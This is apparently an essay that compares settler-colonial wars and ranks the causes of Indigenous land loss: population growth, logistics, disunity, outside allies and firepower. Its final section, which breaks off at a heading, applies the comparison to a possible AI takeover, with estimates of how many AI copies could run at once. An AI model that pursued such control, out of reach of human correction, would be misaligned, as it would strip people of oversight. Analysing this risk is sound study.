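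In *Uprising* (2025), Stephen Gapps argues that warriors from more than 20 nations and language groups fought a coordinated war between 1838 and 1844, along an arc from Port Phillip to Moreton Bay, the site of Brisbane. He dates its start to the 1838 attack near Benalla. *‘A defiant stand’* (Norman, 2025) sets out his evidence. Groups far apart used similar tactics, such as drawing soldiers into ravines and splitting them into small parties. Steel axe heads reached some groups well before settlers did, so trade networks already linked them and could also have carried news and plans. Some camps held as many as 1,000 warriors, who lived on captured sheep and cattle.

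Gapps also thinks the warriors helped cause the collapse of the pastoral boom in the 1840s, which historians usually blame on drought and over-investment. But Port Phillip's flocks grew rapidly through those years, so it is hard to see the raids as a main cause of a colony-wide slump.

Reviewers have mostly praised the book. Jennifer Debenham, in Professional Historians Australia's *Uprising*, agrees that local histories have made each attack look isolated when it belonged to a wider alliance. Fullagar raises the sharpest doubt in *Method and message*. She admires the research but notes that Gapps says little about how the coordination worked. Clans must have overcome old enmities, as the nations did in Pontiac's War, and she wanted to know how.

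Her question matters because attacks can coincide without coordination. Graziers moved into all these districts during the same boom, took waterholes and provoked the same anger. A Sydney newspaper, the *Empire*, remarked that attacks from Wide Bay to Port Phillip seemed simultaneous. It attributed this to news passing from group to group that officials had become lenient, which would not require a shared plan. There are reports of a meeting and a joint decision in southern Queensland. Gapps has shown that groups across the whole arc were in contact and learned from one another, but a common command or strategy remains unproved.

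### Why settlers' quarrels cost them less

Settlers were also divided. In December 1763, during Pontiac's War, Pennsylvania frontiersmen known as the Paxton Boys murdered twenty peaceful Conestoga people, then marched on Philadelphia to threaten their own government. Traders sold gunpowder to nations at war with their colony. The authorities in New South Wales enraged many colonists by hanging seven men for the 1838 massacre of Aboriginal people at Myall Creek. In the debate before the War of 1812, Congressman John Randolph of Virginia opposed fighting Britain and blamed "our own thirst for territory" for driving Native people to desperation.

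Quarrels among settlers did less damage, partly because settlers could advance without agreeing with one another. If nine families obeyed a governor's boundary and a tenth crossed it, settlement still expanded. The Indigenous nations defending the land needed nearly everyone to stay united, because a single seller could open land that the rest meant to keep. Colonists fought one another for eight years during the American Revolution, yet Kentucky grew from a few hundred settlers in 1775 to more than 73,000 people by 1790.

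Settler governments could also make people contribute to wars they disliked. After St Clair's defeat, President Washington put 80 per cent of the increase in the federal budget into Wayne's campaign, and Congress took control of policy towards Native nations from the states, which many blamed for provoking those nations. Randolph opposed war in 1812 and lost the vote, and his constituents still had to pay for it. Tecumseh could not compel Black Hoof to contribute to his war in the same way.

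Both sides in Tītokowaru's war disintegrated within five months of each other. After his defeat at Te Ngutu-o-te-Manu, the colonial commander, Thomas McDonnell, blamed everyone but himself, and one unit refused to serve under a new leader. The government dismissed him, disbanded the unit, appointed his hated rival Whitmore and hired other men to fight. Whitmore's authority came from his office, so the colony could replace him too if he failed, but nobody could take over Tītokowaru's army when he lost the mana that gave him his authority.

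Disagreement among settlers also rarely gave Indigenous people fighters or weapons. Sympathetic officials wrote reports, and even the Myall Creek hangings mainly made killers more secretive, according to Debenham. Indigenous nations gained most from divisions among Europeans when one side was a state with its own soldiers and gunpowder, such as France or Britain in North America.

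## Outside powers that withdrew

A European state at odds with the settlers' government gave Indigenous nations a second source of gunpowder and a second market for their furs. The rivalry could also get them better terms. Before 1760, French and British officials knew that a nation they insulted might join their enemy, so they had reason to send presents and be careful in dealings over land.

In the earlier bargaining example, both sides would accept any price between $5,000 and $35,000 for land worth $100,000 rather than fight. Suppose an ally's help cuts the settlers' chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, raises their costs of fighting from $15,000 to $20,000 and lowers the nation's to $10,000. The settlers will now pay up to $60,000, and the nation will refuse anything below $30,000. If the ally leaves, the old prices return, so a settler government that expects the ally to leave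 soon may prefer to wait.

### France gives up the Great Lakes

Pontiac hoped to bring the French back as allies, but France had already given up its claim to the region when he held his council near Detroit. It had signed the Peace of Paris almost eleven weeks earlier, on 10 February 1763, giving up Canada and most of its land east of the Mississippi. It got back Guadeloupe and Martinique, whose sugar was worth far more to it than furs. France had already promised the land west of the river to Spain in a secret treaty of November 1762.

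Pontiac's hope for French help was reasonable given what he knew. News from Europe took months to arrive, French officers still held Fort de Chartres, and some French residents told their neighbours that an army was coming. The commandant, Neyon de Villiers, wrote in September urging the nations to make peace, and his messenger reached Detroit at the end of October. Pontiac went to Fort de Chartres in April 1764 to ask for help again, and Neyon refused. British troops took over the fort in October 1765, nine months before Pontiac made his final peace.

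France never had many soldiers to offer. Canada had perhaps 70,000 colonists in 1760, against more than a million and a half in the British colonies, so the French had worked hard to please their allies. The end of the competition between France and Britain hurt the nations most. Amherst thought he could cut the presents because nobody else was left to give them, and Britain restored them only after the nations went to war.

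### The closed gates of Fort Miamis

After American independence, the Native nations again had an outside power to turn to. In 1783 Britain ceded the country south of the Great Lakes to the United States without consulting the people who lived there. But it kept its garrisons at Detroit, Niagara and Michilimackinac, and its agents continued to supply the nations. In February 1794 Lord Dorchester, the governor at Quebec, told a Native delegation that Britain and the United States would probably be at war within the year.

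That spring the British built Fort Miamis on the Maumee River, on land they had ceded eleven years before. Pratt (1999) told a House committee that two companies of regulars held it with thirteen guns, to block an American attack on Detroit and protect the Indian Department's storehouses. Warriors retreating before Wayne gathered there. On 16 August they asked him under a flag of truce to halt for ten days. The American Battlefield Trust's *America's First Conquest* describes this as a way to gain time while more men assembled.

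Wayne won at Fallen Timbers on 20 August, and the warriors fled to the fort. The British had promised them protection there, according to the National Park Service's *Historical overview of Fallen Timbers Battlefield and Fort Miamis*, but the garrison would not let them in, and they had to go on to Swan Creek. The British commander, Major William Campbell, feared that opening the gates would start a war with the United States. Wayne burned crops and traders' buildings within range of the fort's guns and exchanged angry letters with Campbell, but neither side fired. Wayne thought the fort too strong to storm.

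In November 1794, the American envoy John Jay signed a treaty in London in which Britain agreed to leave its posts on American soil by June 1796. The Indigenous nations went to the talks at Greenville in 1795 knowing that the British garrisons would leave.

Hunger also pushed the confederacy towards peace, although British agents fed many families at Swan Creek that winter. But the confederacy had fought on after losing its corn in 1790, when it could still hope that British soldiers would join in. After August 1794 it knew that Britain would send supplies for a war with the United States but no soldiers. It lost that hope in the same few months that Wayne built his new forts, so nobody can say which mattered more.

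### Britain and Tecumseh

British interest in the nations revived when Canada seemed in danger. After a naval clash in 1807 nearly led to war with the United States, officials in Upper Canada (now southern Ontario) decided they needed Native allies. They worked through Matthew Elliott, an Indian Department agent at Amherstburg, across the river from Detroit, who had married a Shawnee woman and spoke Shawnee. Elliott sent supplies to the Prophet's town. According to American Indian magazine, he was to encourage an alliance privately while Britain publicly denied it, and British officers complained that he was too eager.

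British supplies armed Tecumseh's followers, but they also gave the United States a reason to attack Britain. Many Americans blamed Native resistance on British agents rather than on the loss of land, and President Madison made the same accusation when he asked Congress for war in June 1812. Many concluded that the quickest way to end the resistance was to conquer Canada.

The alliance did well at first. General William Hull crossed from Detroit into Canada with about 2,000 men, then lost his nerve and went back. Major General Isaac Brock followed him with few regular soldiers, and Tecumseh's warriors made up much of his force. Brock warned Hull that he might be unable to control the warriors once fighting began. On 16 August Hull surrendered Detroit with hardly a fight. OurOntario credits Native fighters with a key part in this victory and the one at Queenston that October, and records that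 they captured 500 Americans at Beaver Dams in 1813 without British help.

Brock died at Queenston. His successor in the west, Henry Procter, preferred to defend British territory and more than once ordered his troops to fall back without telling his allies. His supplies and the food for thousands of warriors and their families around Amherstburg came by water. By September 1813 the flour had almost run out, and the British squadron sailed to reopen the route. On 10 September an American squadron under Oliver Hazard Perry captured all six British ships.

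Procter decided to retreat but did not explain why. At a council on 18 September, Tecumseh reminded him that Britain had made peace with the Americans in the previous war without telling its allies, and that the British garrison at the Maumee had shut its gates on those allies. If the British meant to run, he said, they should leave their guns and ammunition to people who would stay and fight. Procter promised to make a stand farther back, and Tecumseh reluctantly went with him.

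They made that stand near Moraviantown on the Thames River on 5 October, against a much larger American army. The British line broke within minutes. American Indian magazine says Procter ordered the flight, while the National Library of Medicine's *1812* says only that the troops fled. Tecumseh's men fought on alone until he was killed. A court martial later convicted Procter of mishandling the retreat.

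Procter managed the retreat badly, but he had good reason to leave. The British could not feed an army at Amherstburg without control of Lake Erie, so Tecumseh's plan to stay would probably have failed within weeks. The nations had depended on that supply line but had no ships to defend it.

### The buffer state at Ghent

Tecumseh had joined the British hoping to recover the land that Native nations had ceded at Greenville and afterwards. British negotiators took up part of this aim when peace talks opened at Ghent in August 1814. *Ghent, Treaty of*, an encyclopedia entry, lists their opening demands, which included a Native barrier state south of the lakes, American land in Maine and Minnesota, and the removal of American forces from the Great Lakes. The British proposed the Greenville line as the boundary, beyond which neither Britain nor the United States could buy land.

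The National Park Service's *Summer 1814* explains that the British wanted this zone as a buffer between the two countries, so it would have protected Canada as well as the nations. The Americans refused outright, mainly because it would uproot thousands of settlers and threaten westward expansion, according to American Battlefield Trust's *The Treaty of Ghent*. The American delegates put the number of settlers at about 100,000. Few Americans had entered the region by the time of the Treaty of Greenville in 1795, but nineteen years later they outnumbered its entire Native population.

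Britain gave up the demand within two months, probably because ministers saw that the Americans would break off the talks over the buffer state and, after twenty years of war with France, were unwilling to go on fighting for it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Ghent* connects the decision with the collapse of the Native coalition, but Tecumseh had been dead for ten months when the British first asked for the buffer state, so the collapse cannot be the whole reason. The British defeat at Plattsburgh, on Lake Champlain, cannot be the whole reason either, because the Americans accepted a weaker article on 13 October, after Britain had heard of its capture of Washington but before news of Plattsburgh reached Ghent.

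The weaker article became Article IX of the treaty. The United States promised to end its wars with Native nations and restore the possessions, rights and privileges they had held in 1811, if they also stopped fighting. Britain made the same promise. Because the baseline was 1811, the United States kept the land it had acquired in the Fort Wayne purchase of 1809 and earlier.

In 1815 American commissioners made peace with more than a dozen nations, near St Louis and at Detroit, but returned no ceded land. Edward Nicolls, a British officer in Florida, told the Creeks that Article IX of the Treaty of Ghent entitled them to the land Jackson had taken from them in August 1814. The American government replied that the treaty did not cover the Creek War, which had ended earlier. Britain did not press the claim. In 1817 the nations of north-western Ohio ceded nearly all the land they had left there.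 OurOntario counts more than two hundred treaties after the War of 1812 in which Native nations gave up land.

### The settlers' own outside power

Settlers had outside help too, and in New Zealand they could hardly have invaded the Waikato without it. About 1,000 British regulars were in the colony when war began in 1860. By March 1864 the forces on the Crown's side numbered about 14,000: some 9,000 imperial troops, more than 4,000 colonial troops, and a few hundred kūpapa.

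Other counts run higher. NZHistory's *War in Waikato* gives 12,000 imperial and 4,000 colonial soldiers, against fewer than 5,000 part-time Māori fighters. Te Ara's *Empire and Commonwealth* gives 18,000 imperial troops alone, but Taylor gives 18,000 as the total for imperial and colonial forces, which fits the other evidence better. Imperial soldiers therefore made up two-thirds to three-quarters of the army. Without them, the colony would have had about as many men as the King. If four-fifths of the colony's men had guarded the road, as in October 1863, fewer than a thousand would have been left to advance.

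British taxpayers paid for most of this. Edward Cardwell, a former colonial secretary, told the House of Commons in 1867 that more than 10,000 men had been costing £1 million a year, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1867*. That was up to £100 a man, or nearly £6 for every settler in New Zealand, including children. The colony had agreed in 1860 to pay £5 a man, but from 1861 Britain returned that money to help pay for Māori administration.

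Hensley (1957), in *The withdrawal of the British troops from New Zealand, 1864-1870*, explains that Britain had undertaken to protect Māori in the Treaty of Waitangi, so it kept control of policy towards them and accepted the cost of defence. Settlers wanted to control that policy but were slower to pay for defence. While Britain paid, they could gain land from a war that cost them little.

Macdonald (2019), in *Woolwich to Wellington*, argues that New Zealand before 1870 was a garrison colony rather than a settler one. About 20,000 British soldiers served there between 1842 and 1870, and their presence deterred resistance even when they were not fighting. Some also became settlers, including perhaps 800 men who stayed when the 58th Regiment left in 1859. Her argument corrects accounts that explain the settlers' power by population alone. But she seems to overstate the contrast, since the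 garrison was protecting a fast-growing settler population.

In 1864 Britain asked New Zealand to pay for any troops beyond one free regiment, at £40 a year for each infantryman and £55 for each artilleryman. The colony chose to do without the extra troops. An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *British Troops in New Zealand* (1966) records that five and a half regiments left in 1866 and others followed in 1867, until only the 18th remained.

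After Tītokowaru and Te Kooti beat colonial forces in 1868, the colony changed its mind about the withdrawal of British troops. General Trevor Chute kept the 18th Regiment back on his own responsibility, and the colonial parliament offered to pay for up to 1,000 men for five years. Lord Granville, the colonial secretary in London, refused. According to the Wellington ministers' summary of his despatch, in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Correspondence with the New Zealand Commissioners*, he thought British troops would encourage a policy that was "pregnant with danger", and he advised the colony to give back land and recognise Māori authority. The ministers complained that someone had translated the despatch into Māori and that it had greatly pleased those fighting the colony. They sent two commissioners to London to plead with Granville, and considered hiring Gurkhas or Sikhs.

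The last imperial regiment left New Zealand in February 1870, and the disaster that ministers had predicted did not follow. The ministers had already admitted that no imperial soldier had fired a shot in three years of war. By May they could report that Māori troops under Te Keepa and Rāpata Wahawaha had driven Te Kooti into hiding with a few followers.

Britain abandoned the settlers in 1870 much as it had abandoned Tecumseh's allies, but with very different results. The settlers numbered about a quarter of a million and could tax, borrow and hire. Britain even guaranteed a £1 million loan for roads and immigration, which helped bring in the migrants of the 1870s. But the withdrawal also made another invasion less likely, and is one reason the King's boundary lasted into the 1880s.

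Settlers in Australia needed less help. Taylor notes that in 1842 the three regiments stationed in New South Wales were spread over about eighteen places, as far away as New Zealand. Police and armed graziers were doing most of the fighting by then.

### What another empire could have changed

Māori had no comparable ally. France had tried to plant a colony in the South Island in 1840, but by the 1860s it did not want to quarrel with Britain over New Zealand. The closest Māori came to foreign aid was a printing press from Austria, given to two Māori who visited Vienna in 1859. The Kīngitanga used it to print its newspaper. In 1884 King Tāwhiao went to London to petition Queen Victoria with complaints about the colonial government, but her ministers referred him back to that government.

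A French supplier could have sent the gunpowder and lead that ran out at Ōrākau. A hostile French fleet would have mattered more, because Cameron's army depended on the sea for its reinforcements and much of its food. But if this help had only delayed the invasion, the delay would have favoured the settlers, whose numbers kept rising while the Māori population fell. To make a lasting difference, an ally would have had to stay, or to win Māori a border that Britain would respect after the ally left.

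Aboriginal nations were even less likely to find such an ally. The Makassar fishermen who visited the north coast came for sea cucumbers and had no army to support them. Another empire that wanted Australia would probably have wanted the same grass and harbours as the British.

Population growth does not always overwhelm a border. In 1812 Upper Canada, north of the Great Lakes, had about 80,000 colonists, while the United States had around ninety times as many people. American settlers never took over Upper Canada, because Britain was prepared to fight for it and Native warriors helped defend it. But Britain brought in its own settlers, and by the 1860s the Crown had acquired nearly all the Native land in what is now southern Ontario.

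## Testing the causes against other cases

Several causes were at work in each of the four main wars, so they offer few comparisons as clean as Upper Canada. In the table, a cause is strong if it did much to decide the outcome, partial if it helped, and absent if it made little or no difference.

| Cause | Pontiac's War | Tecumseh's confederacy | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settler growth | Absent: hardly any settlers north of the Ohio | Strong: four settlers to each Native person by 1810 | Strong: numbers doubled about every seven years to 1848 | Strong: fivefold growth, 1858–74 |
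| Firepower | Partial: cannon and walls saved Detroit | Absent: similar small arms | Partial, then strong once police had breech-loaders | Partial: shells failed against finished pā |
| Logistics | Strong: ships fed Detroit while besiegers had to hunt | Strong: losing Lake Erie starved the British base | Partial: graziers could replace their losses | Strong: road, steamers and depots |
| Disunity | Partial: most of the Six Nations stayed out | Strong: many leaders kept their own treaties | Strong: separate groups, and Aboriginal police | Strong: kūpapa, and tribes that stayed neutral |
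| Loss of an outside power | Strong: France had made peace | Strong: Britain retreated, then dropped the buffer state | Absent: no ally to lose | Absent: no ally to lose |

Of the four wars, Pontiac's War came closest to a draw, and it was the only one fought over land with hardly any settlers. This fits the settler growth explanation. But disunity follows almost the same pattern, with a partial effect in Pontiac's War and strong effects in the other three. To separate the two explanations, we need cases in which Indigenous people were divided but settlers were few.

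### Colonies where settlers stayed a minority

European settlers in Algeria, Kenya and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) took much of the best land and had great political influence for decades, but never came close to being a majority. Paine (2018), in *Colonial Institutions and Democracy*, treats this as the usual pattern. Settlers became the majority in only four cases: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Elsewhere they were mostly a landowning minority that resisted majority rule, and in Africa their resistance often led to wars of liberation.

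| Territory | Settler share of population | Date | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 86% | 1874 | Settlers kept power |
| Australia | about 85% | about 1860 | Settlers kept power |
| South of the Great Lakes | 79% | 1810 | Settlers kept power |
| South Africa | about 20% | 1911 | Majority rule in 1994 |
| Algeria | about 10% | 1954 | Independence in 1962 |
| Rhodesia | 5.4% | 1965–79 | Majority rule in 1980 |
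| Kenya | 0.7% | 1963 | Independence in 1963 |

The figures for Rhodesia and Kenya come from *Colonial population sizes* (2012), a blog post based on Wikipedia. They are rough, but unlikely to be wrong enough to close the gap between 5 and 79 per cent.

The settlers in these three colonies had most of the other advantages on the list, but these were not enough to keep the colonies for them. French and British forces had aircraft, artillery and enough money to stay in the field for years. The settlers' opponents were also divided. By most counts, more Algerian Muslims served with the French army than with the rebels during the war of 1954–62. In Kenya, thousands of Kikuyu joined a government Home Guard to fight the Mau Mau rebels, who were mostly Kikuyu too. Zimbabwe's nationalists had two rival armies, and many of Rhodesia's soldiers were black. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001),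 a study of wars between very unequal opponents, counts the Kenyan war of 1952–56 as a British victory, but Kenya was independent under an African government seven years later.

Rhodesia's white government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. It depended on a small white population, many of whom soon left, while the African population was growing fast. In *Rhodesia's War of Numbers*, Brownell (2008) argues that these population trends directly caused the settler state to collapse in 1979, and that the guerrilla war added to existing strains. The two causes are hard to separate because the war gave white people more reason to leave. New Zealand's settler population, by contrast, grew fastest during the fighting there.

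The African wars also happened much later. By the 1950s world opinion had turned against colonial rule, and rebels could get weapons from communist states and shelter from newly independent neighbours. Algerian fighters had bases in Tunisia and Morocco, and Zimbabwean fighters used Mozambique after Portugal left it in 1975. Algeria's history suggests how much these new conditions mattered. Settlers made up roughly a tenth of the population both in the early 1870s and in 1954. France crushed a large revolt in 1871–72 but gave up the country in 1962, so the settlers' share cannot explain the change.

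Unlike Algeria, the Pacific colony of New Caledonia stayed French. The historian David Chappell notes that settlers became a majority there only in the 1960s, when a nickel-mining boom drew migrants from Europe and elsewhere. Voters rejected independence in three referendums between 2018 and 2021, although supporters of independence boycotted the last one. The case suggests that a settler majority could outlast the age of decolonisation, but the comparison is imperfect because New Caledonia was far smaller than Algeria and cheaper to hold.

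South Africa shows that settlers did not need a majority to take land. White people made up about a fifth of the population in 1911. In 1913 their parliament limited African landholding to about 7 per cent of the country, and white rule lasted until 1994. Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025) points out that French settlers in Algeria could leave for France, while white South Africans had no European state eager to take them in.

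A settler minority needed outside help for as long as it ruled. New Zealand's colony kept growing after the last British regiment left in 1870, but when South Africa held back fuel and ammunition from Rhodesia in 1976, the prime minister, Ian Smith, accepted majority rule in principle within months. Defeated settlers could also lose their land. In *Liberation Wars as Critical Junctures*, Chlouba (2022) finds much less inequality today in countries where Indigenous forces won independence by war, and suggests that the winners destroyed the settlers' property rights.

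Settlers in Africa stayed a minority partly because Africans had long been exposed to smallpox and measles, so their populations did not collapse as Aboriginal Australia's had. The supply of migrants mattered too. In a book reviewed in Spectre, the political scientist Lachlan McNamee argues that people lose interest in frontier land as incomes at home rise. In 1953 a study for the Australian government put the cost of attracting white settlers to New Guinea at about £50,000 each, or a million US dollars in today's money. Australia never found enough of them. Indonesia moved about 300,000 Javanese to the other half of the island in the 1980s for about $5,000 a family. The reviewer objects that McNamee has little to say about Indigenous resistance, which could also raise the cost of settling.

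### Peoples who held out for generations

The Mapuche of southern Chile resisted for longer than any people in the four wars. Between 1598 and 1604 they forced the Spanish out of their towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spain accepted the river as a border. The Mapuche kept their independence until Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883. Chile's population was not growing fast, rising from 1.8 million in 1865 to 2.5 million in 1885, a doubling time of about 42 years. But the Chilean army could now advance from one line of forts to the next, with telegraphs, railways and eventually repeating rifles. Argentina was conquering the plains across the Andes at the same time, which closed the Mapuche's refuge there. Most of the European settlers came after the conquest.

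On the southern Great Plains, the mounted Comanche were the leading power for about a century. Silverman, in the summary that Holden posted, lists them among the peoples who rose partly through better access to guns than their neighbours had. Texas grew from 213,000 people in 1850 to 819,000 in 1870, but few of them lived on Comanche land. Epidemics had already killed most of the Comanche, and in the early 1870s commercial hunters slaughtered the bison that the Comanche ate. In September 1874 American cavalry surprised a large camp of Comanche and their allies in Palo Duro Canyon. The soldiers killed very few people, but they burned the camp's winter food and shot more than a thousand horses. The last free Comanche bands surrendered the following June.

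The United States never removed all the Seminole from Florida. It spent an estimated $30–40 million on the war of 1835–42 and sent about 4,000 people west, or $7,500 to $10,000 per person. Then it stopped, leaving several hundred in and around the Everglades. Another war ended in 1858 when the government paid some of the remaining families to leave. Perhaps two hundred people stayed in swamps that settlers did not yet want.

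Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus Mountains for nearly thirty years. According to Arreguín-Toft, fighters in Chechnya ambushed Russian columns and disappeared into the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees to bring heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

The Mapuche, the Comanche and the Chechens lost when a state managed to keep an army in their country or destroy the food and cover their fighters relied on. All three states could tax and recruit from much larger populations elsewhere, but they did not need rapid settler growth or a settler majority in the places they were conquering.

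### Counting asymmetric wars

Arreguín-Toft's study compares nearly 200 wars. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side still came out at least five times as strong. Stalemates count as failures for that side. His later book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives the weaker side's success rate in each half-century:

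| Period | Wars | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

He attributes these results to the strategies each side used. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare or, on the stronger side, attacks on civilians. The weaker side won 24 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and 63 per cent of those in which one side's strategy was direct and the other's indirect. Wars with mismatched strategies lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 for the others, and he argues that the delay made the stronger country's public give up.

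On a settler frontier, delay could help the stronger side. New Zealand's settler population would have more than doubled in 4.9 years at the growth rate of 1858–64. Settlers also lived beside the disputed land, so they had less reason to tire of the war than taxpayers in London. Arreguín-Toft himself notes that guerrillas have to leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, and that their losses can be too great if the enemy wants to destroy their people.

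Arreguín-Toft's list includes thirteen wars against Native American nations or Māori. The stronger side won eleven of them, or 85 per cent, close to its 82 per cent success rate in all the nineteenth-century wars. By this measure, settler frontiers were not unusual, since powerful states generally won in that century whether or not they sent settlers.

The list is a poor guide to who kept the land, though. In 1868 the United States agreed to abandon its forts in Lakota hunting country, and Arreguín-Toft counts that war as an American failure. By 1877 the United States had won the next war and taken the Black Hills. He leaves out Tecumseh's war and all the fighting in Australia. His rule is to include wars that averaged 1,000 battle deaths a year, but he lists New Zealand, where Cowan counted fewer than 3,000 deaths in nearly three decades. He also measures strength only at the start of each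 war, so he cannot capture settler growth between wars.

Even so, his formula gives a useful estimate of how much New Zealand's settlers depended on Britain. In 1864 the colony had 171,009 settlers and about 4,000 troops of its own, while Māori had about 56,000 people and at most 5,000 fighters. Without British help, the colony would have been only 1.2 times as strong as Māori, far below the cut-off of five. Many Māori stayed neutral or fought for the Crown, so the real gap was wider, but even if only half the Māori population had supported the King, the figure would have been only 2.4.

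In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) asks why governments became worse at defeating rebels. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, summarises his regression analysis of conflicts between 1800 and 2005. Colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose after 1918, when colonial rule was losing its legitimacy and rebels could find foreign support. They did better in new colonies than in old ones, and in societies that had been less developed before colonisation, probably because those societies were more fragmented and officials could find allies more easily.

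His detailed case is the eastern edge of the Cape Colony in southern Africa, a true settler frontier where Britain fought the Xhosa. He gives four reasons for Britain's success. London kept sending money and supplies, no rival empire intervened, local allies provided soldiers and police, and officials made deals with some groups so they could concentrate on others. This is good evidence that supply, disunity and the lack of outside help mattered, but weaker evidence against settler growth, which his statistical analysis does not include.

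### Changing one cause at a time

Another test is to imagine the four wars with one cause removed. The results are guesses, but population figures rule some of them out.

If every Māori tribe had joined the King in 1863, the Māori population of 56,000 could have supplied nearly 19,000 fighting men by the missionaries' rule of thumb. The Crown force peaked at about 14,000. Even if only a third of the Māori fighting men had served at a time, they could have kept 6,000 men in the field all year. Cameron would also have lost the Māori canoe crews who carried some of his supplies. He came close to retreating in February 1864 as it was, so a united Māori force would probably have stopped the invasion.

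Unity would have helped Tecumseh less in battle than in stopping land sales. If the four large southern nations had joined the peoples south of the Great Lakes in 1810, the alliance would have represented perhaps 130,000 people. The United States had 7.2 million, and at 3 per cent growth a year it added 130,000 in about seven months. But if unity had stopped the sales, Harrison would have had to fight for the land he acquired by treaty, and a government that disliked taxes might have taken much longer to win it.

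Equal weapons would have changed little around the Great Lakes, where small arms were already similar. With cannon, Pontiac might have taken Detroit, but Britain could have sent another army. Guns would have mattered far more in Australia. Six or eight Native Police troopers could not have controlled a Queensland district full of people with rifles and a steady supply of cartridges. But well-armed nations in North America still lost their land. Guns would probably have made the conquest of Australia slower and more expensive, and perhaps led to treaties.

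Freezing settler numbers when war broke out would have made the largest difference in three of the wars. The nations in Pontiac's War would probably have kept their country, since Britain soon gave up forts that it could not afford. In Australia, war began almost as soon as the colony did, when it had about a thousand people, and without growth the colony would have remained a small port. A freeze in 1811 would have come too late for Tecumseh to recover Ohio, but there would have been no settlers to fill most of Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin.

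New Zealand had fewer than 80,000 settlers when war broke out in Taranaki in 1860. If their number had stayed at that level, the invasion of the Waikato might still have gone ahead, because most of Cameron's soldiers came from Britain, but the conquest would have been much harder to keep. After the last regiment left, the settlers would have faced nearly 50,000 Māori, with too few people to occupy the confiscated land and too little tax revenue to pay for guarding it.

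### Which causes were basic

Settler growth strengthened most of the other causes. A larger settler population paid more tax and supplied more recruits, drivers and boatbuilders, which improved settler logistics. Growth also worsened disunity among Native nations, because a nation that expected the resistance to fail had more reason to make its own treaty. It made outside allies less likely to hold out for a Native border, as at Ghent.

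The best argument against treating settler population growth as the main cause is that armies often came before most of the settlers. Ohio's population boom followed Wayne's victory at Fallen Timbers, and Chile's European settlers followed its army into Mapuche country. States also conquered Algeria, Kenya and the Caucasus without a settler majority. On this view, states won because they could pay for and supply armies, and settlers then filled the land the armies had opened. The growth explanation can also become circular, because settlers usually need Indigenous land to multiply.

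This argument is largely right about conquest. Money, transport and Indigenous allies explain Cameron's advance better than the number of farmers around Auckland does. It is less convincing about why the losses lasted. Britain and France also won wars in Kenya and Algeria, but their settlers were too few to hold either country once the imperial government stopped supporting them. In Ohio and New Zealand, settlers became so numerous that they no longer needed an imperial army. Explaining the lasting losses by how fast settlers multiplied is not circular, because taking land did not guarantee that growth. Kenya's settlers also took land but never came near a majority.

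Settler growth therefore ranks first as a cause of permanent loss, although disease also helped to create settler majorities in Australia and New Zealand. Logistics ranks second, but would rank first if the question were only why armies won. Disunity ranks third. It made every conquest easier and may have decided the Waikato war, but Algerians, Kenyans and Zimbabweans won independence despite their own divisions. The loss of an outside ally greatly harmed Indigenous peoples around the Great Lakes, but it cannot explain defeat in Australia or New Zealand, where they had no such ally. Firepower ranks last, though it probably decided the fighting in much of Queensland and northern Australia.

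## How AI compares with settlers in numbers and supply

Settler population growth and logistics did the most to decide these wars, and they are also the easiest causes to compare with AI in figures. Some AI researchers fear an AI takeover, an event or process in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. In a takeover, humans would be in the position of the Indigenous nations, facing newcomers whose numbers grew much faster than their own. The newcomers would probably be successors to today's large language models, programs that companies train on vast amounts of text until they can write, plan, program and operate other machines.

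### Copying instead of birth and migration

Settler populations grew through births and immigration. A child took about fifteen years to become a worker, and an immigrant had to leave another place. A trained AI model is a computer file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned.

The number of copies is N = C ÷ c, where C is the available computing power and c is the computing power each copy needs. N rises when the owner gets more chips or when engineers reduce the computing power each copy needs. These gains multiply, so with twice the chips and a model three times as efficient, the owner can run six times as many copies.

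Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. When training ends, the same chips can run many copies at once, so an AI population can grow from zero to millions in days. New South Wales began with about a thousand people, and Australia's settler population took fifty years to reach 150,000.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky made an early estimate of how many copies of an AI system could run at once. He imagined a system that could do any job a person can do remotely, and assumed that training it took 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy took 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The compute used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's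 working-age population.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing. By his figures, 5 million copies working at even ten times human speed could match that country's thinking, though they would often have to wait for experiments, deliveries or slower programs.

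Both men were describing future systems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could already deploy in 2025. It put the output of OpenAI's models at about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5, one of OpenAI's models, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the same output equals that of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so Epoch AI stresses that it does not mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

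### How fast the copies multiply

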